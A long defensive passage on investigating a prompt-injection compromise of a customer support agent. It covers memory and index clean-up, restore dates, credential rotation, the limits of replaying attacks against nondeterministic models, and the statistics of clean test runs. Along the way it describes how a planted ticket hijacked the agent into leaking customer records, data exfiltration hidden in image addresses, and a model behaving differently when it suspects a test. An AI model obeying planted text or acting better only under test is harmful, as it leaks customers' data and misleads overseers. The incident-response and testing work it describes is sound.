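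The best of seven procedures, which deleted every entry from an untrusted source, scored 0.64 and eliminated four of the five kinds of poison. The fifth kind hid an instruction inside a legitimate memory from a trusted source, and the only automatic procedure that removed any of it was destroying the store. *memorywire* recommends setting such entries aside for a person to review. The test used the project's own software and favoured its approach, so an independent test would be useful.

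Deleting every note from an untrusted source would remove almost all of the support agent's useful notes, because they come from customer tickets and every customer is an untrusted source. The company would do better to delete only what came from the ticket that carried the injection. That works only if the memory system recorded the ticket as the source of each note. If it recorded only that the support agent wrote the note, the note would appear to come from a trusted source.

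*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes exposing poisoned memories with weak cues and then suppressing them, but it notes the same difficulty of separating bad memories from the useful knowledge around them. Evidence for such defences is generally thin. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 cases where a source linked a safeguard to an attack. Only 278 of those cases involved a direct test of the safeguard against that attack.

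The company can treat each store differently. It loses little by rebuilding summaries, caches and the retrieval index, because it can regenerate them from the original documents. The agent's notes are harder to replace because some may exist nowhere else. If the company has complete logs of what the agent read, it can delete the notes on its list and inspect the rest. Without those logs, it would be hard to justify keeping any note written after the first exposure unless someone has checked it against its source.

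### Choosing a restore point

The date on which staff noticed the problem is the wrong basis for choosing which backup to restore. Restoring the backup from 11 March, the day before the company switched the agent off, would bring back the note, the summary and the weekly export.

The right backup date differs from store to store. The agent first read the ticket on 5 March, so the memory backup from the night of 4 March predates the note. The indexing program copied the ticket into the retrieval index on the night of 3 March, so the company needs the 2 March backup of the index, even though the agent behaved normally for two more days. The ticket database has held the original ticket since the attacker filed it, so staff have to quarantine it there before the indexing program runs again.

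Staff can date the first exposure by searching every store for the attacker's address and for distinctive phrases from the ticket, then taking the earliest match. They should also check older tickets from the same sender. A search will miss reworded copies, so the read logs are better evidence where they exist. If the logs don't go back far enough, the company can't treat any backup as known-good and would have to start with an empty memory and rebuild the rest from original documents.

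A backup made before the known attack may still contain the effects of an earlier one that the company hasn't discovered. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore recommends rebuilding memories and retrieval indexes from records with known provenance, rather than restoring whole databases without inspecting them. For the support agent, staff could load the 4 March backup on an isolated machine, inspect it, and then add back newer notes whose sources they have checked.

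Other agents can undo this work. If the billing agent still holds the attacker's address and shares its memory with the support agent, the address will return at the next synchronisation. The paper recommends blocking synchronisation until every connected agent is clean. It also recommends keeping backup accounts out of the reach of ordinary agents, with at least one copy offline or under separate administration, in case an attack targets the backups. The paper reports no recovery experiment, so this advice rests on analysis, but each step closes an obvious way for the poisoned data to return.

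More frequent backups would reduce the work the company loses. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that saving an agent's state takes more resources as its context grows, and favours saving only what has changed since the last snapshot.

### Replacing credentials

The company should replace every key, password and login token that the support agent could use during the compromise or could read in tickets, files or tool settings. The attacker never had the agent's password, but the planted text could have led the agent to reveal one. Replacing only the credentials that appear in outgoing messages is less safe, because an agent can leak data in a form that a log search misses. The EchoLeak attack, for example, sent data out inside the web address of an image.

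The agent should stay off while staff replace its keys, since an agent that still holds the poisoned note could leak the new ones. Staff can confirm that an old key no longer works by trying to use it. They also need to check what anyone did with it before they revoked it, because replacing a key doesn't close an account the attacker opened with it. For stolen cloud credentials, the Coalition for Secure AI has responders disable the keys, then review their permissions and search the access logs for data that left.

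### What the company can't undo

El Hamraoui and colleagues define a change as irreversible if the agent has no operation that would restore the previous state using the information available at recovery. By this definition, the same action can be reversible at one company and irreversible at another. If the support agent had overwritten a customer's delivery address, the company could restore the old one only if it had kept a copy.

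*Can You Undo It?* (2026) also ties reversibility to the recovery tools an organisation has, and sorts agent actions into five classes on that basis. Under its scheme, the organisation is responsible for supplying backups and for making sure that a restore doesn't overwrite later changes. For example, if the customer has moved since the attack and entered a new address, restoring the old one would create a new error.

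Some actions cannot be undone but can be compensated for. If the support agent had paid an improper refund, for example, the company could try to recover the money. The saga pattern, an old database technique, breaks a long transaction into steps and pairs each with a compensating step. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* classifies actions as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and gives email as an example where compensation fails.

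The company can delete the weekly export, and if it never ran, there is nothing else to repair. The company can't retrieve the customer records that the agent emailed on 5 March, but it can identify the affected customers, tell them what the attacker received, and help them deal with the consequences. It may also have to tell a regulator. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that leaks of personal data from AI systems can fall under EU data protection law and US state laws, and advises organisations to consult lawyers.

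A screen that offers to "roll back" an agent could hide this distinction from the user. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a better design for agents that operate ordinary software. Before a rollback, the screen previews the steps it will reverse and marks the effects it can't compensate for automatically. A company without such a tool can keep the same list by hand, recording each outside action and what staff did about it.

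### Why the agent can't certify itself

The support agent may not reliably tell staff whether its memory is clean, because it would search the same memory with the same software and interpret the results with the same model. The search returns only the records that best match the question, usually ten in the tests by Shen and colleagues. A note listing an approved email address doesn't look much like a question about attacks, so the model might never see it, and if it did, the note would look like company policy.

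The agent also can't see most of the places where the attack left traces. It can't tell from its own memory whether the billing agent copied the summary or whether last week's backup contains the ticket.

El Hamraoui and colleagues require that any recovery tool be immune to the content that misled the agent. A second language model could also be misled, because it has to read the planted text to judge it. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target AI forensic tools and suggests running them in isolated environments. Staff can use a model to find notes that deserve a closer look, but they should list the database's contents themselves to confirm that the misleading note is gone.

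## Does reproducing the attack mean anything when the model is nondeterministic?

After cleaning the support agent's memory, staff can test the agent by replaying the original ticket in a safe copy of the system. One replay would be enough to test the patched order page, because the database treats the same input the same way every time. The support agent, however, might leak customer records on one run and send a harmless reply on the next, even if nothing has changed. Replays are still worth running because a successful attack shows that the agent remains vulnerable, but a clean replay is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

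### Why the same ticket can lead to different behaviour

A model writes one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary at each step. The software turns the scores into probabilities and usually samples a token, meaning it picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a simplified example of a customer support agent choosing among four actions. The agent has a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, 20.2% of escalating the case, 14.2% of asking a question and 1.9% of denying the request. If it received the same message many times, it would escalate about one time in five.

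A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours high-scoring tokens. If token *i* has score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*zⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens *j*. The example uses a temperature of 1, and lowering it to 0.5 raises the chance of an order lookup to 86.9%. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should produce the same output.

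In practice, reproducing the attack often doesn't mean anything. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers sent the openly available model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" while 8 gave it as "New York City".

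The researchers trace the differences to rounding and to how servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The model's scores for possible next tokens can therefore vary slightly with how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

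When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the faster of their two versions took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

Other developers have built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running models on servers. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a server's total output fell by 56% when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed repeatable output. It suggests that this slowdown may be why deterministic operation is largely confined to debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) tested another method with 32 prompts on each of three models. Every prompt gave the same output alone as in a batch of 32, though the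 outputs were at most eight tokens long.

Batching isn't the only cause of nondeterminism. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied caching, in which a server reuses earlier work on the beginning of a prompt. The researchers sent requests one at a time so that batching could not explain any differences. Caching matters for agents because they resend a growing prompt at every step. Nondeterminism can also affect accuracy as well as wording. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites research in which accuracy on the same test questions varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

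A company that runs its own model could run it in a slow deterministic mode while investigating an incident. A company that rents its model usually can't control how the provider's servers group requests, and may not be replaying the attack on the same model. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recording tool for agents, says that the weights and routing of such models change without notice.

The agent's surroundings change too. A web page may have a new paragraph, or a customer may have closed an account. Small differences can grow because each step depends on the ones before it. If an agent had a 95% chance of repeating its original choice at each step, it would repeat an entire 20-step run only 36% of the time.

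Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured this instability in groups of cooperating agents doing tasks on the web. They reran 54 successful runs three times each at temperature zero, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. They also reran 536 failed runs from the beginning, three times each, and a language model judged that the same failure recurred in 68% of attempts. These failures were ordinary mistakes, not attacks, so the percentages don't carry over to prompt injection. But they do show that a real failure may not recur even when the task, settings and model name are the same.

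### What counts as reproducing the attack?

A replay could reproduce the agent's exact words, its harmful action, or the chain of causes that led to the action. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, show how much the choice of comparison can affect the result. They replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, by executing the code the agent had originally written. They didn't call a model, so sampling could not cause any differences.

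Only 42 of the 71 replays matched the original in their printed text, database changes and test results. 66 matched when Liu and Lu ignored the printed text, and 70 matched when they compared only the test results. Most of the text mismatches were trivial. In 25 replays the first difference was how long a login would remain valid, and 24 of those ended with the same database changes as the original. But four replays matched the original's text and test results and still left different data in the database.

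When deciding whether to restore the support agent, the harmful action matters far more than the agent's exact words. An email that contains customer records does the same damage whether it begins "Hello" or "Dear colleague". Staff should define the harmful action in terms they can check in a tool's log, such as "the agent sent at least one customer record to an address outside the company". If the cleaned agent does this in a replay, by any route, the company shouldn't give it back access to both customer records and email.

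Staff need to know what caused a leak to know what to repair. If the cleaned agent leaks the records again because it obeyed the ticket, the changes meant to make it resist planted text have failed. If it leaks them because it relied on a leftover summary that lists the attacker's address, the clean-up has failed. The email in the log could look the same in both cases.

An agent can also get a good result for the wrong reason. In one of Luan and colleagues' tasks, the agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The original run failed because the web pages the agents read lacked the weather data. In a rerun, the agents still had no data but guessed 30% from general knowledge, which was the accepted answer. Similarly, a support agent could pass a replay because the customer lookup happened to time out, leaving it with no records to send.

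### Confirming the cause, measuring a baseline and checking the fix

To confirm the cause, staff replay the attack on a preserved copy of the compromised agent and try to find out which text led to which action. They can first read back the recorded run without calling the model. An earlier paper on the same recording tool, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), calls this forensic replay and distinguishes it from test replay, in which a live model receives the recorded inputs. Staff need test replay to learn what the agent might do later, because forensic replay only shows what it did on 5 March.

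Running the attack repeatedly on the unrepaired copy and counting how often the harmful action occurs gives a baseline for the same test on the repaired agent. Without that baseline, clean runs after the repair are hard to interpret, because the attack may have failed most of the time before it.

Luan and colleagues found the same problem in research on repairing agents. Asking an agent to reflect on its mistake and try again fixed 4.29% of the failures with three attempts, and adding a second agent as a critic fixed 3.73%. Running the task again with no advice fixed 6.90%. Anyone who had tested only the advice might have credited it with successes that came from trying again.

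The baseline and the later test should use the same model version. If the provider updates the model between them, the company won't know whether the repair or the update changed the result. Staff can reduce this risk by alternating runs of the unrepaired and repaired agent during the same few hours.

Only some repairs need to be tested with a live model. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) describe software that replays chosen steps from a recording and runs the rest live. They tested it on six small incidents, including an email sent too widely and a payout to a substituted account. For each incident, they replayed the model's recorded tool call and ran the tool live. In all six, the test failed when the tool had no safeguard and passed when it had one. Replaying every step from the recording failed both versions of the tool, because it returned the old harmful result without running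 the new code.

The support agent's company could use this method to check a new rule that blocks email to unapproved addresses. Staff would replay the recorded request to email the customer records and confirm that the tool refuses it. If the tool is ordinary software, one test is enough, because the refusal doesn't depend on the model. But the test can't show whether the model still follows the ticket, and neither can Chawla and Koul's experiment, which used only simulated models. If the repair is a new set of standing instructions or a newer model, staff have to run the model live many times.

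### Why a success proves more than a failure

If the ticket hijacks the support agent in 30% of runs, a single replay would come out clean 70% of the time even if nobody had repaired anything. In the Feynman experiment, a tester who stopped after ten answers would probably have missed the version that appeared 8 times in 1,000. The attack could also fail on replay for reasons that wouldn't make the agent safe against the next ticket: the record of the original prompt was incomplete, a web page had changed or the provider had updated a filter.

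A single successful attack is much stronger evidence than a single failed one. If the repaired agent reads the ticket and sends test records to an outside address, it still has the weakness, because an agent without the weakness could not have done so. One success is enough to justify keeping the agent off, although staff would need more runs to estimate how often the attack works.

A successful reproduction counts only if the test was fair. If staff accidentally loaded the old memory, they have shown only that the old memory is dangerous, and if they left out a filter that the live system uses, they have shown only that the agent is vulnerable without it. They should also check that the agent wouldn't have taken the same action without the planted text.

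Staff should use the agent's normal settings when they measure the baseline and check the repair, even though setting the temperature to zero would make replays more consistent. Hydari and Iqbal recommend runs with fixed settings for diagnosing a problem, but warn that such runs don't show that an agent in service will behave the same way every time. In their example, an agent choosing among four actions would always look up the order at temperature zero. If escalating the case were the harmful choice, a test at that setting would miss it, although the agent escalates 20.2% of the time at its normal setting.

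### What a useful replay needs

The company has to start recording before an incident. The Coalition for Secure AI advises keeping the standing instructions, the user's prompts, and the model's settings and raw output, because a model generally won't produce the same output again. Hydari and Iqbal add tool results, retries, safety filter decisions and every change to the agent's stored state. For the support agent, the record should include the following.

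| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The full context of every model call, including retrieved documents and the list of tools | Staff have to guess what the model read |
| The model's name and exact version | A clean run may come from a newer model |
| Temperature, other settings and any random seed | The harmful choice may become more or less likely |
| The model's raw outputs, including failed attempts | Staff can't find where the replay departed from the original |
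| Every tool call and its result | Live sources may return something different |
| Memory and the retrieval index at the start of the session | The replay may leave out the effects of earlier sessions |
| The versions and decisions of filters and approval checks | Staff can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped the attack |
| The time and order of events | Expired logins and changed schedules may alter the result |

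Staff should choose the memory snapshot carefully because the attack on the support agent took place over several sessions. To test whether the ticket alone can hijack the agent, they should load the memory from the night of 4 March and give the agent the ticket. To test whether the stored text alone can produce the weekly export, they should load the memory from the night of 9 March and give the agent the other customer's request from the next day. Replaying the ticket with clean memory would not test the effect of the stored text.

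Even a good record may leave something out. Liu and Lu reconstructed one run in two ways, and the two copies had the same printed text, database contents and test results. When they then sent both copies the same password-reset request, the copies gave matching replies but stored different data. The copies were at different points in their sequence of random numbers, which none of the earlier checks had compared. Companies that rent their models also can't preserve the model itself, so they can no longer replay the attack on a version once the provider withdraws it.

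These records will contain customers' personal data and perhaps passwords. Chawla and Koul's software removes sensitive values before it stores anything. A company that does the same should check that this doesn't delete part of the planted text or change the record so much that the agent reacts differently. Replacing each real customer with a consistent invented one is less likely to spoil the test than blacking out every name.

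### Running it safely

An agent could do real harm during a live replay, so staff have to prevent that while keeping the situation realistic. They can give the support agent an email tool that reports success and logs the message without sending it. The customer database can hold invented customers, and the refund tool can credit a test account. Chawla and Koul advise using an isolated environment when a live step could destroy something. In Liu and Lu's experiment, each replay ran without network access and could not alter its input files.

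The substitute tools should return the same kinds of answers as the real ones. If the fake database returns an error whenever the agent looks up a customer, the attack will fail for a reason unrelated to the repair. During the test, the agent also shouldn't share memory with the billing agent or use any working password.

Staff need to restore the same snapshot before every run. The attack makes the agent save a note, so without a reset the second run would begin with a poisoned memory and the runs would no longer be comparable. The test transcripts also contain the planted text, so staff should keep them out of the folders that the indexing program reads.

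### Removing one element at a time

Once the replay produces the harmful action reasonably often, staff can look for the cause by removing one element, rerunning the test with everything else the same, and comparing how often the harmful action occurs. A single run without the element would prove very little because the agent's behaviour varies.

Suppose staff replay the 10 March session, in which the agent read the poisoned summary and created the weekly export. The results below are invented.

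| What the agent's memory contained | Runs that created the export |
|---|---|
| Everything from the original session | 12 of 20 |
| Everything except an unrelated note about delivery times | 13 of 20 |
| Everything except the summary | 11 of 20 |
| Everything except the misleading note | 12 of 20 |
| Everything except the summary and the misleading note | 0 of 20 |

Removing one bad item changes little while another remains, as in the MemAudit tests with heavily poisoned memories. To check whether either item is enough to cause the export, staff can add only the summary to clean memory and run the test, then do the same with only the note. If the export appears in both cases, they have to remove both items.

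Deleting a passage also shortens the prompt and shifts the text that follows, which could change the model's behavior regardless of what the passage said. Replacing the passage with harmless text of about the same length makes the comparison fairer.

Staff can save time by replaying the early steps from the recording and running the model live only from the step they want to study. When Luan and colleagues did this with their 536 failures, they reproduced the original failure in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% for complete reruns. The advantage was about 26 percentage points when the recording supplied at least nine steps, and about 10 points when it supplied two or three.

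This method is good for finding causes but can give a misleading attack success rate. It places the agent at the dangerous step every time, whereas an agent that starts from the beginning may never get there. The baseline should therefore come from complete runs.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

Companies that run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have to decide which reports to accept when an attack works only some of the time. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched on 25 March, accepts reports of planted text that can reliably hijack an agent and make it perform a harmful action or leak a user's sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026).

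ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that a problem must also have clear steps that would address it, because the programme rewards bug fixes, not requests for general product improvements. Researchers may attack only test accounts they own.

A threshold makes sense for this purpose. OpenAI's staff have to see the problem themselves before they can pay for it or pass it to an engineer, and an attack that works half the time will usually appear within a few attempts, while a rare one could take hundreds. The rule also discourages people from running an attack many times and submitting the one run that worked. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google likewise calls reproducibility key to giving product teams details they can act on, and says that language models' varying outputs make reports harder to reproduce and assess.

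A 50% threshold would be far too high for restoring an agent, because it would let the company restore a support agent that leaked customer records 49% of the time. Even an attack that worked on 10% of attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tickets, assuming the attempts were independent. OpenAI's published average success rate for indirect injections against GPT-5.6 Sol was under 4%, so a typical attack in that test would fall below the threshold, yet OpenAI continues to train its models against such attacks.

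The consequences of a mistake are different too. If OpenAI turns away a real but unreliable attack, it loses a useful report and a researcher loses a payment, whereas the help desk company's customers may lose their data if it wrongly dismisses one. OpenAI may also consider flaws outside its listed categories case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have specific remedies.

The announcement also doesn't specify how many attempts a researcher must make. One success in two attempts and 500 in 1,000 both give 50%, but two attempts give a much less precise estimate of the true rate. A company testing a repaired agent has to state the number of runs as well as the percentage.

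## How many clean test runs are enough?

Suppose staff replay the malicious ticket 40 times against the repaired support agent and it never leaks a customer record. Because the agent's behaviour varies, it could still leak one on the 41st run. The number of clean runs needed differs between agents, because it depends on how often attackers will try and how much harm one successful attack would do. But staff can calculate which leak rates 40 clean runs rule out.

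### What zero successes can show

If an attack has probability *p* of working on any one run, and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of 40 clean runs in a row is less than one in a million if the attack works 30% of the time, and 67% if it works 1% of the time. Staff who see 40 clean runs can therefore rule out a 30% success rate, but not a 1% rate.

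By convention, statisticians often rule out a rate if the chance of seeing *n* clean runs at that rate is below 5%. The highest rate that staff can't rule out, called the 95% upper confidence limit, therefore satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Clean runs, with no successes | 95% upper limit on the attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
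| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, the limit is close to 3/*n*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for a small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3. To make the limit ten times lower, staff need about ten times as many runs.

This shortcut, called the rule of three, comes from medicine. Later papers credit it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" in 1983. In "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred" (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read a report of an operation with no complications, or when they have not yet seen a disaster in their own patients.

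The same calculation applies to clean test results for AI agents. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had a clean result in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks such an agent will meet, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 2.3%.

For 40 clean runs, statistical software may give an upper limit of 8.8% instead of 7.2%. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that a standard 95% interval allows 2.5% for error at each end. When no attacks succeed, only the upper end matters, so the interval gives 97.5% confidence. Either method is acceptable if staff choose it before they see the results.

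Staff should choose the number of runs in advance. An agent with a true attack success rate of 5% has a 13% chance of passing a 40-run test. If it fails and staff retest it after an ineffective change to its instructions, it has another 13% chance of passing. Over five such tests, it has about a 50% chance of passing at least once. A company that reports only the last test would then present an unrepaired agent as repaired.

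Some statisticians object to basing decisions on the upper limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a cautious limit can backfire when used in further calculations, because it is a pessimistic figure, not a best estimate. The paper recommends a Bayesian method, in which the analyst starts with a prior (a judgement of how likely each possible rate was before the test) and updates it with the results. It recommends basing the prior on real information where possible, since priors meant to express ignorance can give different results. For example, after 40 clean runs, two common priors of this kind give average rates of 2.4% and 1.2%.

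The objection is a good one when a company is comparing the costs of two options, because a best estimate is then more useful than a worst case. It is less persuasive when the company is deciding whether to restore an agent, because the people choosing the prior may be the ones who want the agent back, and they can't skew the upper limit as easily.

### Comparing the agent before and after the repair

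The upper limit depends only on the runs after the repair. Staff also need the baseline from the unrepaired agent to tell whether the repair made a difference.

Suppose the ticket made the agent leak records in 12 of 40 runs before the repair and in none of 40 afterwards. If the repair had done nothing, the 12 leaks would be scattered at random among the 80 runs. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, puts the chance of all 12 falling in the first 40 at about 1 in 10,000 (one-sided *p* ≈ 0.0001). The agent has clearly improved against this ticket, but its attack success rate could still be as high as 7.2%.

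Now suppose the ticket worked in only 2 of 40 runs before the repair, and again in none of the 40 runs after it. This is very little evidence that the repair worked. If the repair had done nothing, both successes would fall in the first 40 runs about a quarter of the time (*p* ≈ 0.25). An unrepaired agent with a true attack success rate of 5% would pass all 40 later runs 13% of the time.

The baseline is also uncertain. With 2 successes in 40 runs, the true rate before the repair could plausibly have been from 0.6% to 17%. More runs both before and after the repair would help. If staff saw 10 successes in 200 runs before and none in 200 after, the one-sided *p* would fall to about 0.0009 and the upper limit on the remaining rate to 1.5%.

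Even very large tests can fail to show which of two models is more vulnerable when successful attacks are rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the test results published with the model, compares it with Opus 5 on tasks that involve operating a computer screen. Out of 2,800 attempts against each model, two succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5. Anthropic says the difference is indistinguishable from noise. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to Fable 5.1 would occur about 23% of the time.

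Staff often need to combine results from several tests. Suppose the agent completes 40 clean runs on each of five routes (tickets, help pages, emails, attachments and saved notes). The upper limit on the failure rate is 7.2% for each route. Adding the five limits gives 36%, which is far too pessimistic, because if all five rates were 7.2%, five clean sets would occur only about three times in ten million. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies this as a shortcoming of the rule of three, since combining its results makes the estimate increasingly pessimistic. Staff can use each limit to judge its own route, but they shouldn't add the limits together.

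### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For 1,000 attempts, that chance is 63% if *p* is 0.1%. If *p* is 0.05%, the rate OpenAI measured for its own direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, it is 39%.

Combining this formula with the upper limit shows that a short test is weak evidence. After *n* clean runs, the highest attack success rate that staff can't rule out would give attackers a 1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*) chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts. After 40 clean runs, that chance is 53% for ten attempts. To reduce this worst-case chance to 5%, the company needs about 58 clean runs for every attempt it expects.

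The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance, but measurements of real models show that this is often wrong. In January 2025, CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute) used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces built by researchers at ETH Zurich, to attack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacker had five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to emailing out a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each attack and 80% with 25 attempts.

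If attempts were independent, a 57% success rate per attempt would have led to a success within 25 tries almost every time. Later models show the same gap when attackers get many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th when the agent worked through a graphical interface without safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

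Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, has newer figures from Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections. The table below compares the measured results with the formula's predictions.

| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five goals | 57% | 80% within 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
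| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan, September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 | About 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan, September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 | About 1% |

The measured rates are lower because attacks differ widely in how often they work, and the formula uses only the average. Suppose half of all planted tickets work on the support agent 10% of the time and the other half never work. The average rate is 5%, so the formula predicts an 87% chance of success within 40 attempts. But an attacker who picks one ticket at random and files it 40 times has only a 49% chance, because the ticket may be one that never works. An attacker who can tell which tickets work, and files one of those 40 times, has a 98.5% chance.

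These percentages also depend on the test. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in the July results that Schneier reproduced to 4.8% in September. The September results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and also included the older models that answer some requests in Opus 5's place.

Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* specifies that the 15 attacks were different, so these rates don't measure how often repeating the same attack succeeds.

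Many deployers would not find such figures in their provider's documents. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published by mid-2026, and only Anthropic showed how attack success rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3.

### When a clean run counts for less than it seems

The upper limit is valid only if the runs are independent, they test the agent that customers will use, and staff can recognise a successful attack.

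Runs of similar prompts aren't fully independent. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios, with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, all in ten scenarios. Successes spread at random would have appeared in about 26 scenarios. With safeguards on, every attempt failed. The 95% upper limit on the attack success rate with safeguards is 0.27% if all 1,100 attempts count as separate tests, but 2.7% if each scenario counts as one test.

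The company has the same problem if it runs ten versions of the ticket ten times each. If repeated runs of one version were fully independent, the runs would count as 100 tests and the limit would be 3.0%. If they always gave the same result, the runs would count as only ten tests and the limit would be 25.9%. The actual limit is somewhere between the two, so testing a new version of the ticket usually adds more evidence than repeating an old one.

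The model can change too, sometimes within a single test. When Fable 5.1's safety classifiers detect a risky cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The rule of three would put Fable 5.1's rate below about 0.8%, but the classifiers determined which requests it answered, and those may have been the easier ones.

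An update can also change the mix of models. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests in early testing of the next version, Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If a company tested its agent on one version and restored it on the other, a different model could answer many of the same requests. Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, clean runs will overstate how safe it is.

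Even specialists often make mistakes in the test itself. CAISI had to fix bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios before using them. Gray Swan discovered that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" for earlier Anthropic system cards had let the model reason before it answered.

A faulty grader, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, is especially dangerous because it can record leaks as clean runs. If the grader catches 80% of leaks at random, staff can correct for the misses by dividing the upper limit by 0.8, which raises it from 3.0% to 3.7% for 100 clean runs. But a grader that checks only the email log will miss every leak sent inside a web address, as in EchoLeak, and more runs won't help. Staff should test the grader first by giving it transcripts that contain known leaks.

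The rule of three works well for surgical complications but less well for prompt injection, partly because attackers choose inputs they expect to succeed. CAISI staff and UK colleagues wrote new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On tasks they had not used to develop these attacks, the success rate rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81% with the new ones.

Clean runs against a weak attacker can't put an upper limit on a strong attacker's success rate. In Anthropic's coding tests of Opus 5, a recent model, Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts, while a version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. Both attackers had trained on those scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reasonably considers this much more generous to attackers than real conditions, where they don't know the system and risk detection each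 time they try.

Attackers can also build on a failed attempt, as when a customer replies to the support agent's first answer. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* compares single messages with longer conversations across 15 models. The attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% to 24.7% when the attacker could continue the conversation, while the rate against Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. Many of these attacks tried to make a model produce forbidden content, so the rates don't apply to agent hijacking. Still, the company can't calculate the success rate of a ten-message conversation by treating the messages as ten independent attempts, each with its single-ticket rate.

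### Choosing a tolerable rate

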